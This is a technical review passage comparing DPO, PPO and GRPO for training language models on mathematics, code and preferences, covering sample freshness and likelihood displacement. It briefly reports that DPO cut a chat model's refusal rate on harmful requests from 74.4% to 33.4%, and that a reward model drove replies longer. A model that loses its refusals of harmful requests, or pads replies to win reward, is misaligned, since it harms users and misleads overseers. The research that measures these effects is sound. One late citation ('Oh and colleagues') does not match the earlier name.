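Ivison and colleagues also noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps on mathematics and reasoning problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that this may explain PPO's better reasoning scores. It can only be part of the explanation, because their GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard prompts already included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

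### What a larger reward model added

PPO can use a reward model larger than the policy. Using UltraFeedback data, Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, so most of the benefit was in mathematics.

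A larger reward model did not by itself guarantee the gain. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on a broader mixture of preference data, including some for mathematics, PPO reached only 51.5% on GSM8K. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, were also a poor predictor of PPO's results. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 79.8 on RewardBench, and PPO reached 51% on GSM8K with it. The one trained on UltraFeedback scored only 61.0, but PPO reached 53% with it.

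The best GSM8K result, 62%, came from combining a 70-billion-parameter reward model with prompts from the GSM8K training set. Offline DPO could not have used these prompts without stored answers. But part of this gain comes from using a reward model five times the size of the policy, which the DPO runs did not use. A fairer test of the two algorithms would also use the large reward model to label pairs of answers for DPO.

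The results were less favourable to both methods when Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, a stronger starting model for its size:

| Training | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| PPO, 70B reward model and extra mathematics and coding prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 |

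With the small reward model, PPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on reasoning, although the paper states that DPO did better, and both scored below the SFT model. Only the large reward model improved reasoning, and no version improved coding. Adding prompts meant to help with these skills lowered the reasoning score by 20 points. Ivison and colleagues had reused their earlier training settings without tuning them for the new model, which may account for some of these losses.

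### A near tie in Tülu 3

The 2024 paper on Tülu 3, a later family of models in the same series, also compared DPO and PPO and found almost no difference. In early experiments on UltraFeedback, neither method improved on the SFT model, which averaged 55.7 over a range of benchmarks. DPO averaged 55.2, and PPO averaged 54.5 and 55.5 with two strengths of KL penalty.

A variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length did better, with a best score of 57.3, but it scored as low as 46.8 when the learning rate, β and number of epochs were changed. This range is much larger than the difference between DPO and PPO.

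Later in development, the team trained a reward model on its DPO preference data and ran PPO on the same prompts. It tried several KL penalties and learning-rate schedules for PPO, but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much machine time. The team therefore used DPO for preference data and kept PPO mainly for verifiable rewards.

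This comparison provides limited evidence about complex reasoning because the published result is an average over many skills. It does show that PPO's lead on general preference data is small enough to disappear when nobody tunes the reward model.

### Later comparisons with checked answers

Since 2025, most comparisons have used mathematics problems with known answers, and many have replaced PPO with GRPO. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large collection of competition and school problems. They used an automatic check of the final answer as the training signal. They also tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons, although iterative DPO ran on separate code. Scores are accuracies averaged over 16 attempts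 at each problem.

| Method | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

Iterative DPO more than doubled the base model's average score, although it had failed on competitive programming. It achieved 87% of PPO's improvement and 77% of GRPO's. Most of the gap with PPO came from Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, and the two were tied on OlympiadBench.

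Rejection sampling beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points, even though it ignores wrong answers and has no critic. In this method, the model generates four answers to each problem, is trained on the correct ones, and repeats the process with new answers. In this experiment, imitating the right answers was more effective than learning from the contrast between right and wrong answers through the DPO loss.

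In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that a version of GRPO outperformed DPO on easier problems but tied with it on harder ones. Li trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using pairs built from each model's own answers for DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%, up from 31.2% before training. On the harder MATH benchmark, GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. No model had trained on MATH, so these scores measure how well skills transferred from GSM8K, and do not show which method would do better after training on problems of that difficulty.

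Model size made a difference here too. At half a billion parameters, DPO scored 34.0% on GSM8K, slightly ahead of GRPO at 32.5%. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models, but DPO did well on them. At 7 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, compared with 76.4% for SFT.

Some of these differences may reflect answer format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the marking program accepted any format and 10.7% when it required a particular one. Li suggests that GRPO's advantage on GSM8K comes largely from learning the format. But at 1.5 billion parameters, scores under the two marking methods differed by less than 1.4 points, so it is hard to attribute the 8.9-point lead to formatting alone.

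Li also tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None beat the original by a statistically significant margin, and the best reached 53.9%, still below GRPO.

Reinforcement learning has not outperformed DPO in every comparison. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) used process rewards, which score the individual steps of a solution as well as its final answer. On logic problems with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DPO with process rewards beat PPO with the same kind of reward. DPO also finished in under 16 hours on four GPUs, while PPO and GRPO each needed more than 40. GRPO did considerably better than PPO in that study, so the result may reflect trouble with PPO in particular.

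*Afterburner* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and GRPO for training models to make code more efficient. The model trained with GRPO, which learned from running its programs during training, achieved the largest gains and kept improving the code over repeated rounds. Because the goal was efficiency, the result is weaker evidence of how well each method trains models to find correct solutions.

### GRPO, DPO and the quality of written reasoning

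A correct final answer can come with a poor explanation. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) asked whether GRPO or DPO produces more faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that reflect how the model reached its answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tested them on 200 GSM8K questions.

| Model size | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, GRPO |
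|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% |

DPO was ahead at the two smaller sizes and GRPO at the two larger ones. At 14 billion parameters the difference was only three questions out of 200, but GRPO had a clearer lead on the two measures of faithfulness. One used a language model to check whether the written reasoning logically supported a reference explanation, and GRPO scored 0.491 to DPO's 0.314. For the other, a larger model rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness, and GRPO scored 0.748 to DPO's 0.576. Both measures are based only on the text, so they show that GRPO's explanations were better but not that they matched the model's internal process.

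The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, partly because the study gives no score for the untrained models. Li measured 75.8% on GSM8K for the untrained 7-billion-parameter version, but used a different prompt and answer format. DPO's 43.5% may therefore mean that training made the model worse or that the model struggled with the format. Both methods also collapsed at 3 billion parameters, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to using the same training settings at every size.

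The two methods also used different training data. DPO used about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for three epochs. GRPO used a similar number of GSM8K problems for one epoch, with separate rewards for the correct answer, the right format and consistent use of numbers. Rewarding correct answers during training gives a model an advantage on a test of correct answers, whatever the algorithm.

### Several differences at once

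Every one of these comparisons changes more than the loss function. The table sets out what differed in four of them.

| Comparison | Answers for DPO | Answers for reinforcement learning | Source of the signal | Critic in the reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, APPS | Base model's programs and dataset solutions | New programs during training | Test cases for both | Yes |
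| Ivison and colleagues | Stored pairs | New answers during training | Same labels, but PPO used a reward model | Yes |
| Xiong and colleagues, GRPO | New answers in each round | New answers during training | Answer check for both | No |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Stored pairs | New answers during training | Preference labels for DPO, four reward functions for GRPO | No |

DPO's lack of a reward model cannot explain its losses on APPS or in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, because the methods compared there used the same automatic checks. GRPO, like DPO, has no critic, so the lack of one cannot explain why GRPO beat iterative DPO. Lacking either component could still contribute to DPO's deficit on general preference data, where PPO had both.

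The effects of the DPO loss and the age of the training answers are harder to separate. In all four comparisons, the reinforcement learning run used a different loss and learned from more recent answers. It often also trained for longer and generated far more text. On APPS, for example, PPO trained for 16 epochs and made many more attempts at each problem than the five programs DPO learned from. Separating these causes requires runs that keep the DPO loss and change only how recently the model wrote its training answers.

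## Experiments that vary how fresh the training samples are

One explanation for DPO's weak results on reasoning is that the model learns too little from stored answers about the mistakes it makes now. Researchers can test this by keeping the loss fixed and changing how recently the model wrote its training answers.

### Why the age of an answer could matter

A language model builds each solution on its own earlier lines, so it needs to continue well from the partial solutions it reaches. In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two conditions for success: the model must reach a useful partial solution often enough, and it must then be likely to take the right next step. Training on the model's own answers improves its choices at the partial solutions it reaches. Answers from other sources can show it solutions it would rarely find, but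 they may never pass through the points where it goes wrong.

Suppose a model usually solves a certain kind of equation by expanding the brackets, and often drops a minus sign. A stored preference pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, both using substitution. DPO can teach the model to prefer the correct one, but neither solution contains the sign error the model makes when expanding brackets.

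Answers also go stale during training, even if the model wrote all of them at the start. If training cuts the rate of sign errors from 30% to 1%, the stored rejected answers still contain as many sign errors as before and none of the new mistakes that training may have introduced. DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the policy learns less and less from a fixed dataset.

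### Early tests on summaries and chat

Two studies from 2024 tested the idea on tasks other than reasoning. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues used IPO, a close relative of DPO whose loss pushes the margin between two answers towards a fixed target. The offline version learned from stored pairs. In the online version, the current policy generated the pairs, and a preference model trained on the same stored data labelled them. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the four tasks were summarisation, helpful replies, harmless replies and general chat.

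For a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

Online training also exposes a model to more varied answers, which could explain its advantage even if freshness doesn't matter. To check, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. When the pairs were in their original order, the new model reproduced the online run almost exactly. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat task. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. So on most of the tasks, it mattered that the model trained on each answer at about the time it would have written it.

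Better answers did not make up for a lack of fresh ones. Offline training barely improved on SFT when both answers in each pair came from the final online policy, even though that policy was much stronger than the starting model. It worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

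In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied when fresh samples help. Their tasks were toy problems with sequences of ten tokens, replies scored only on length, and general instruction following, so they did not test mathematics or code either. When the reward favoured very short replies, which the starting model seldom wrote, more frequent sampling led to faster learning and better results, and online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO. When the reward favoured replies of average length, which the starting model already wrote often, the age of the samples hardly mattered.

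The starting model also seldom writes a correct solution to a hard problem. This suggests that fresh samples matter more for difficult mathematics than for summaries, although neither study tested this.

### From offline to online DPO on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the test on mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that can already follow instructions, on about 257,000 problems with known answers from the NuminaMath collection. A copy of the model wrote several answers to each problem, a program checked the final results, and one correct and one incorrect answer formed the preference pair. About half of the problems in a typical batch gave no such pair, so the researchers skipped them.

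The runs differed in the synchronisation interval s, the number of updates before the copy of the model that writes answers receives the latest weights. The semi-online runs on mathematics used s = 10 and s = 100. With 64 problems per update, one pass through the training set takes about 4,000 updates. Even at s = 100, the copy therefore receives new weights about 40 times per pass, compared with typically once in iterative DPO.

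The offline run used the same problems and checking program as the other runs. This rules out the new scorer and extra prompts that usually accompany a move from offline to online training. The offline answers came from the starting model, so they were fresh when training began, which makes this a mild test.

The table shows accuracy on three problem sets, with standard errors in brackets. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and AMC23 is a small set from an American school competition.

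| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
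| GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on MATH500 and 44% on the NuminaMath test set. Online DPO's lead was 5.0 points on MATH500 (about 2.5 standard errors) and 3.2 points on NuminaMath (about 4 standard errors). AMC23 has too few problems to distinguish the methods.

Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO, and there is no sign that s = 10 was better than s = 100. On this task, the model needed answers from a fairly recent version of itself, but not necessarily the latest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless.

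The standard errors come from sampling answers 50 times at test time. They include random variation in generating answers but not in training, so a second training run with the same settings could differ by more than the standard errors indicate.

### A reference model that moved as well

In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also updated the reference model along with the copy that wrote the answers, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Updating the reference loosens the KL penalty, which could account for some of the five-point gain on MATH500. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report an offline run with an updated reference, which would have shown how much.

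Their experiments on open-ended instructions avoid this problem because every method kept its reference model fixed. A reward model ranked the answers, and GPT-4 judged the trained models on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, offline DPO 53.2%, semi-online DPO (s = 10) 81.6% and online DPO 83.1%. Fresh answers clearly helped on this task even with a fixed reference, although the task tests general helpfulness more than reasoning.

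On mathematics, the moving reference also kept online DPO stable. With a fixed reference, the model was more likely to write shorter and shorter answers, and its accuracy on validation problems fell. Lanchantin and colleagues found that shorter answers were more often correct at the start of training. They suspect that the collapse happened partly because the model can learn this misleading pattern when training is unstable.

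### What the tie with GRPO implies about the loss

Online DPO scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and 0.8 points higher on NuminaMath, differences small enough to be chance. Both methods learned from equally fresh answers checked by the same program, so if the DPO loss caused DPO's poor record on reasoning, online DPO should have scored lower.

Changes to the loss made little difference either. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, so that DPO learned from all the answers, as GRPO does. They also tried adding the GRPO loss to this version and, in a separate experiment, adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

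GRPO tied with online DPO only when it had enough answers per problem to compare. With four answers, it scored 55.7% on MATH500, three points below online DPO. It scored 58.1% with eight, the number used in the main comparison, and 57.6% with twelve.

This is good evidence that training with the DPO loss can work as well as GRPO for mathematics, at least at this level of difficulty and for the one starting model tested. The results don't rule out a difference of two or three points, and they include no direct comparison with PPO, which beat DPO on competitive programming.

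### Choosing the correct program from a list

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) later examined fresh samples at three model sizes. They trained models to read a competitive programming problem and two to five candidate programs, reason at length, and then name the one correct program. Random guessing would be right 32.1% of the time.

The starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to write long reasoning. Each method trained for 781 updates on the same 50,000 examples. For GRPO, the current model generated 16 answers per example. For DPO, Venkatkrishna and colleagues sampled 100 answers per example in advance from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and split the rejected answers evenly among the sizes. Many of the stored answers therefore came from a larger or smaller model than the one being trained.

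The table shows average accuracy on four test sets. RAFT is a form of rejection sampling.

| Method | Training answers | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct answers | Stored | 18.7% | 39.9% | 58.6% |
| RAFT | Fresh at every update | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| DPO | Stored | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Batch-online GRPO | Refreshed every four updates | 39.0% | 55.5% | 75.3% |
| GRPO | Fresh at every update | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

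GRPO's lead over DPO fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. But the two methods differ in both their loss and how fresh their training answers are, and the study did not run online DPO to separate these effects. SFT and RAFT offer a cleaner comparison because both imitate correct answers. RAFT's fresh answers added 13.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 12.9 at 7 billion and 8.6 at 14 billion.

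The smallest DPO model scored below chance because only 43% of its responses contained a readable choice. The rest typically ran on without reaching one. Dividing its accuracy by that share suggests that about half of its readable choices were correct, compared with 45% for the GRPO model, which almost always gave a readable choice. Much of the 23-point gap therefore reflects unfinished responses, though the DPO model is not necessarily the better judge, since it may have finished mainly on easier examples. GRPO may have avoided the problem because it penalised unreadable answers as the model produced them, which training on a fixed set of pairs cannot do.

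At 14 billion parameters, the gap between DPO and GRPO varied widely between tests. When the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the test cases, DPO scored 67.6% and GRPO 66.8%. When the programs contained misleading comments or false claims about their correctness, DPO scored 71.1% and GRPO 83.7%.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also used the trained models to choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a newer set of programming problems. The 14-billion-parameter DPO model picked a working program for 23.8% of the problems, and the GRPO model did so for 24.8%. Perfect selection would have reached only 26.2%, which left little room for a difference to show.

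At the largest size, DPO cost $7.09 per update, including the cost of creating the stored pairs, while GRPO cost $36.99, or 5.2 times as much. Over the whole run, that is roughly $5,500 for DPO and $28,900 for GRPO. The gap was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters, where DPO cost $5.95 per update and GRPO $7.81, because a small model generates fresh answers cheaply and the stored pairs cost the same to create for every size.

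It is easier to train a model offline to judge programs than to write them. A judge chooses among at most five verdicts, and a slip in its reasoning need not change its choice, whereas a model writing a program has to get every essential line right and can fail in many more ways than a stored dataset is likely to cover. *Aletheia* therefore does not show that offline DPO would come within seven points of GRPO at writing programs.

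### How fresh is fresh enough?

The two studies had different results for slightly stale samples. Lanchantin and colleagues found no loss from refreshing the samples every 100 updates. In *Aletheia*, refreshing GRPO's answers every four updates instead of every update lowered accuracy by 5.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.6 at 7 billion and 5.3 at 14 billion.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not write long reasoning before it answers, and their version of GRPO includes later improvements. The DPO and GRPO losses may also respond differently to old answers. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the interval only for DPO, which makes no assumption about which model wrote an answer. GRPO assumes that the answers come from roughly the current policy and needs a correction when they do not. In *Aletheia*, the run with older answers also used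 a different form of this correction and much tighter clipping limits, so the age of the answers may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

If this reading is right, DPO tolerates old answers better than GRPO does, though its tolerance has a limit. Running semi-online GRPO on the mathematics problems, or semi-online DPO on the judging task, would test this directly.

### Why iterative DPO failed on competitive programming

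The success of semi-online DPO on mathematics seems to conflict with the programming results of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every level of APPS. Both studies let a model write answers and used an automatic check to sort them into pairs. They differed in almost everything else:

| | Competitive programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Code Llama, 7B to 34B, after SFT on example solutions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
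| Source of new answers | Base model, with no number of rounds given | Current model, refreshed every 1, 10 or 100 updates |
| Answers per problem | Five | Several (eight in the GRPO run) |
| If no answer is correct | Dataset solution becomes the chosen answer | Training skips the problem |
| What the check requires | A whole program that passes every test case | A matching final answer |

The name "iterative DPO" may account for part of the conflict. If the base model wrote all the programs before training, as the description suggests, the method was closer to offline DPO than to any of the semi-online runs. Its failure would then be weak evidence about DPO with frequently refreshed samples.

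The chosen answers are a second likely cause. Even the 34-billion-parameter SFT model found a correct program within five attempts on only about 10% of interview-level test problems. If the training problems were similarly hard, most pairs at that level matched a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed attempts. The two programs would differ in style, layout and choice of algorithm as well as in correctness. DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences, so the model may have learned to recognise human-written code instead of correct code. On the mathematics problems, the model wrote both answers in every pair, so style was much less useful for telling them apart.

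This is an inference from the two set-ups, but other results support it. Xu and colleagues found that DPO depended heavily on starting from a model trained on similar solutions. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on summaries and replies, pairs that the starting model was likely to write also worked better.

A third difference is how often the model succeeds. If each attempt has a 4% chance of being correct, five attempts include at least one success 18% of the time, eight attempts 28% and 64 attempts 93%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved about a third of the NuminaMath test problems per attempt, so it produced usable pairs much more often. Refreshing the samples frequently would not by itself have solved this problem for Code Llama, because online DPO would have had to skip most of the hard problems or make many more attempts at each.

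The mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues fall between these two cases. Their iterative DPO, which used new answers in each round, improved the model greatly but still performed worse than GRPO, as one would expect if refreshing the answers between rounds only partly solves the problem of stale samples.

It is still unclear how much each difference contributed. A decisive experiment would train Code Llama on APPS with DPO at s = 100, using only the model's own programs and the same number of attempts as PPO. Neither study includes this experiment, so the evidence that fresh samples close the gap comes from mathematics, not competitive programming.

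### What online DPO gives up

Online DPO brings back the step of generating answers during training. This step took up nearly all of PPO's training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and eight more for generating answers, with software to pass new weights from the training GPUs to the other eight.

Refreshing the samples less often recovers some of the lost efficiency, because with s = 100 the model can answer all 6,400 problems for the next 100 updates in parallel. DPO also trains on only two answers per problem, which takes less memory than training on a whole GRPO group, although the model may have to generate several answers to get one right and one wrong.

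Online DPO also needs a scorer, and the choice of scorer can matter as much as the freshness of the answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on general chat prompts with a reward model trained on human preferences, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Replies also grew longer, because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. A checking program takes almost no compute, but for proofs and other work without a simple check, online DPO needs a reward model or another language model as judge.

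Online training can be less stable too. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they changed a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied during semi-online and online training on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. They tried to prevent this by adding a reward for variety, with mixed results. A model that writes nearly the same answer every time will less often produce both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, so DPO has fewer pairs to learn from.

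## Measurements of how DPO changes the probability of correct solutions

Offline DPO can lower its loss while making the correct solutions in its training data less probable. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so both can become less likely if the rejected one falls further. In the earlier example, training moved the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −39 and the rejected one's from −42 to −45. Final values of −44 and −50 would give the same margin of 0.4, but the chosen answer would be about 55 times less likely than under the reference model, instead of 2.7 times more likely.

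Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

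Long solutions may be especially vulnerable to small falls in token probability. If the probability of each token in a 200-token solution falls by only 2%, the log-probability of the whole solution drops by about 4. Such a change might go unnoticed in a chat reply, but in a calculation small losses compound across steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time completes the whole chain 67% of the time, but only 44% of the time if its accuracy per step falls to 96%.

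### Displacement with one prompt and one-word answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement happens even in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

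| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token, start → low point | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

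The first case is harmless, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other cases, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability shifted to tokens with the opposite meaning. The displacement also occurred in models trained without SFT.

The cause is how a model scores tokens. Its output layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. When DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In a simplified example, the vectors have one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards agreement. A unit step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that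 of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. This improves the score of "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

Razin and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for real token vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. Their proof makes one simplifying assumption, that training can adjust each internal representation freely.

### How a correct and an incorrect solution pull on each other

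Two solutions to the same mathematics problem usually have much in common. Suppose a school buys 5 single pens and 12 boxes of 8 pens, and a model has to find the total number of pens.

| Answer | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 + 5 = 101 |
| Rejected | 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 + 5 = 91 |

Seven of the ten numbers and symbols are the same in both answers. The opening "12 × 8 =" cancels from the loss because both answers begin with it. The later "+ 5 =" does not cancel, because it follows 96 in one answer and 86 in the other. DPO therefore makes it more likely after 96 and less likely after 86. But adding the single pens is correct in both cases, and the network processes the two contexts almost identically. If the downward push is stronger than the upward one, the model may become less likely to add the 5 even after a correct multiplication.

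The condition for this can be written down. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the network's weights would have to move to raise each one. A DPO update moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

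If the gradients are at right angles, the product g_w · g_l is zero, so the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If they are instead 30 degrees apart, with lengths of 1 for g_w and 1.5 for g_l, the chosen answer changes by 1 − 1.30 = −0.30 and the rejected one by 1.30 − 2.25 = −0.95. The margin grows by 0.65 even though both answers become less likely.

In *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients of chosen and rejected responses while training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared pairs of solutions to MATH problems with pairs of assistant replies and with one-word labels for film reviews. On MATH, the upward push on chosen responses and the downward push on rejected ones were most nearly opposed, and the rejected solutions consistently had the larger gradients,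 which is the combination in which chosen answers lose probability. The three datasets differ in subject, origin and length, so the comparison does not prove that steps shared by the chosen and rejected solutions are responsible.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* gives more direct evidence that the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions are coupled. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on correct solutions alone also raised the log-probabilities of incorrect solutions to the same problems, which stayed close to those of the correct ones. Lowering the probability of incorrect solutions can therefore be expected to lower that of correct ones.

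### Similar representations and a data filter

Razin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score that predicts which preference pairs will cause displacement. They add up the model's internal representations at every position of an answer, giving one vector H_w for the chosen answer and another, H_l, for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

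This score uses the formula above for the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, but with the sign reversed and representations in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the log-probability will fall.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the severity of displacement exactly in every model. The chosen answers became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring groups.

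A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. This is evidence against the simplest version of the shared-token argument, in which overlapping words are enough to cause displacement. Displacement depends on whether the model represents the two answers similarly. However, the test used UltraFeedback, which consists mainly of general requests, so it provides weaker evidence about solutions that share most of their algebra.

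In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer also tended to be longer than the chosen one. Lanchantin and colleagues found that shorter solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so the rejected solution in mathematics may often be the longer one. If so, this difference in length would also make pairs of solutions prone to displacement.

DPO can weaken the very behaviour it is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues used it to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of replies that each model had written itself. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so the preferred and rejected replies were similar. The refusal rate of one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Having the model generate its own answers just before training therefore does not prevent displacement.

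Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. This worked better than adding a term to the loss to keep the chosen replies likely. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

Razin and colleagues did not test the filter on mathematics, where it could have a serious drawback. It would discard most of the data and keep the pairs whose solutions differ most, which may be least informative about where a solution went wrong. Step-level methods do the opposite, using pairs whose answers are identical up to the first error.

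### The imbalance between chosen and rejected answers

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO increasingly concentrates on suppressing rejected answers. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and find that

(∂L/∂π_l) / (∂L/∂π_w) = −π_w / π_l

where π_w and π_l are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. With log-probabilities of −39 and −45, the ratio is about 400. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's gradient shrinks to nothing.

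This overstates the imbalance, because the result depends on taking gradients with respect to probabilities. The two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues add that reward-model training has no such imbalance, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to the reward. DPO's gradient with respect to its implicit reward is balanced in the same way.

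A milder imbalance does exist inside the network. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to that token's own score is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.01 for a chosen token with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a rejected token with probability 0.01. This is consistent with the larger gradients that Oh and colleagues measured for rejected solutions.

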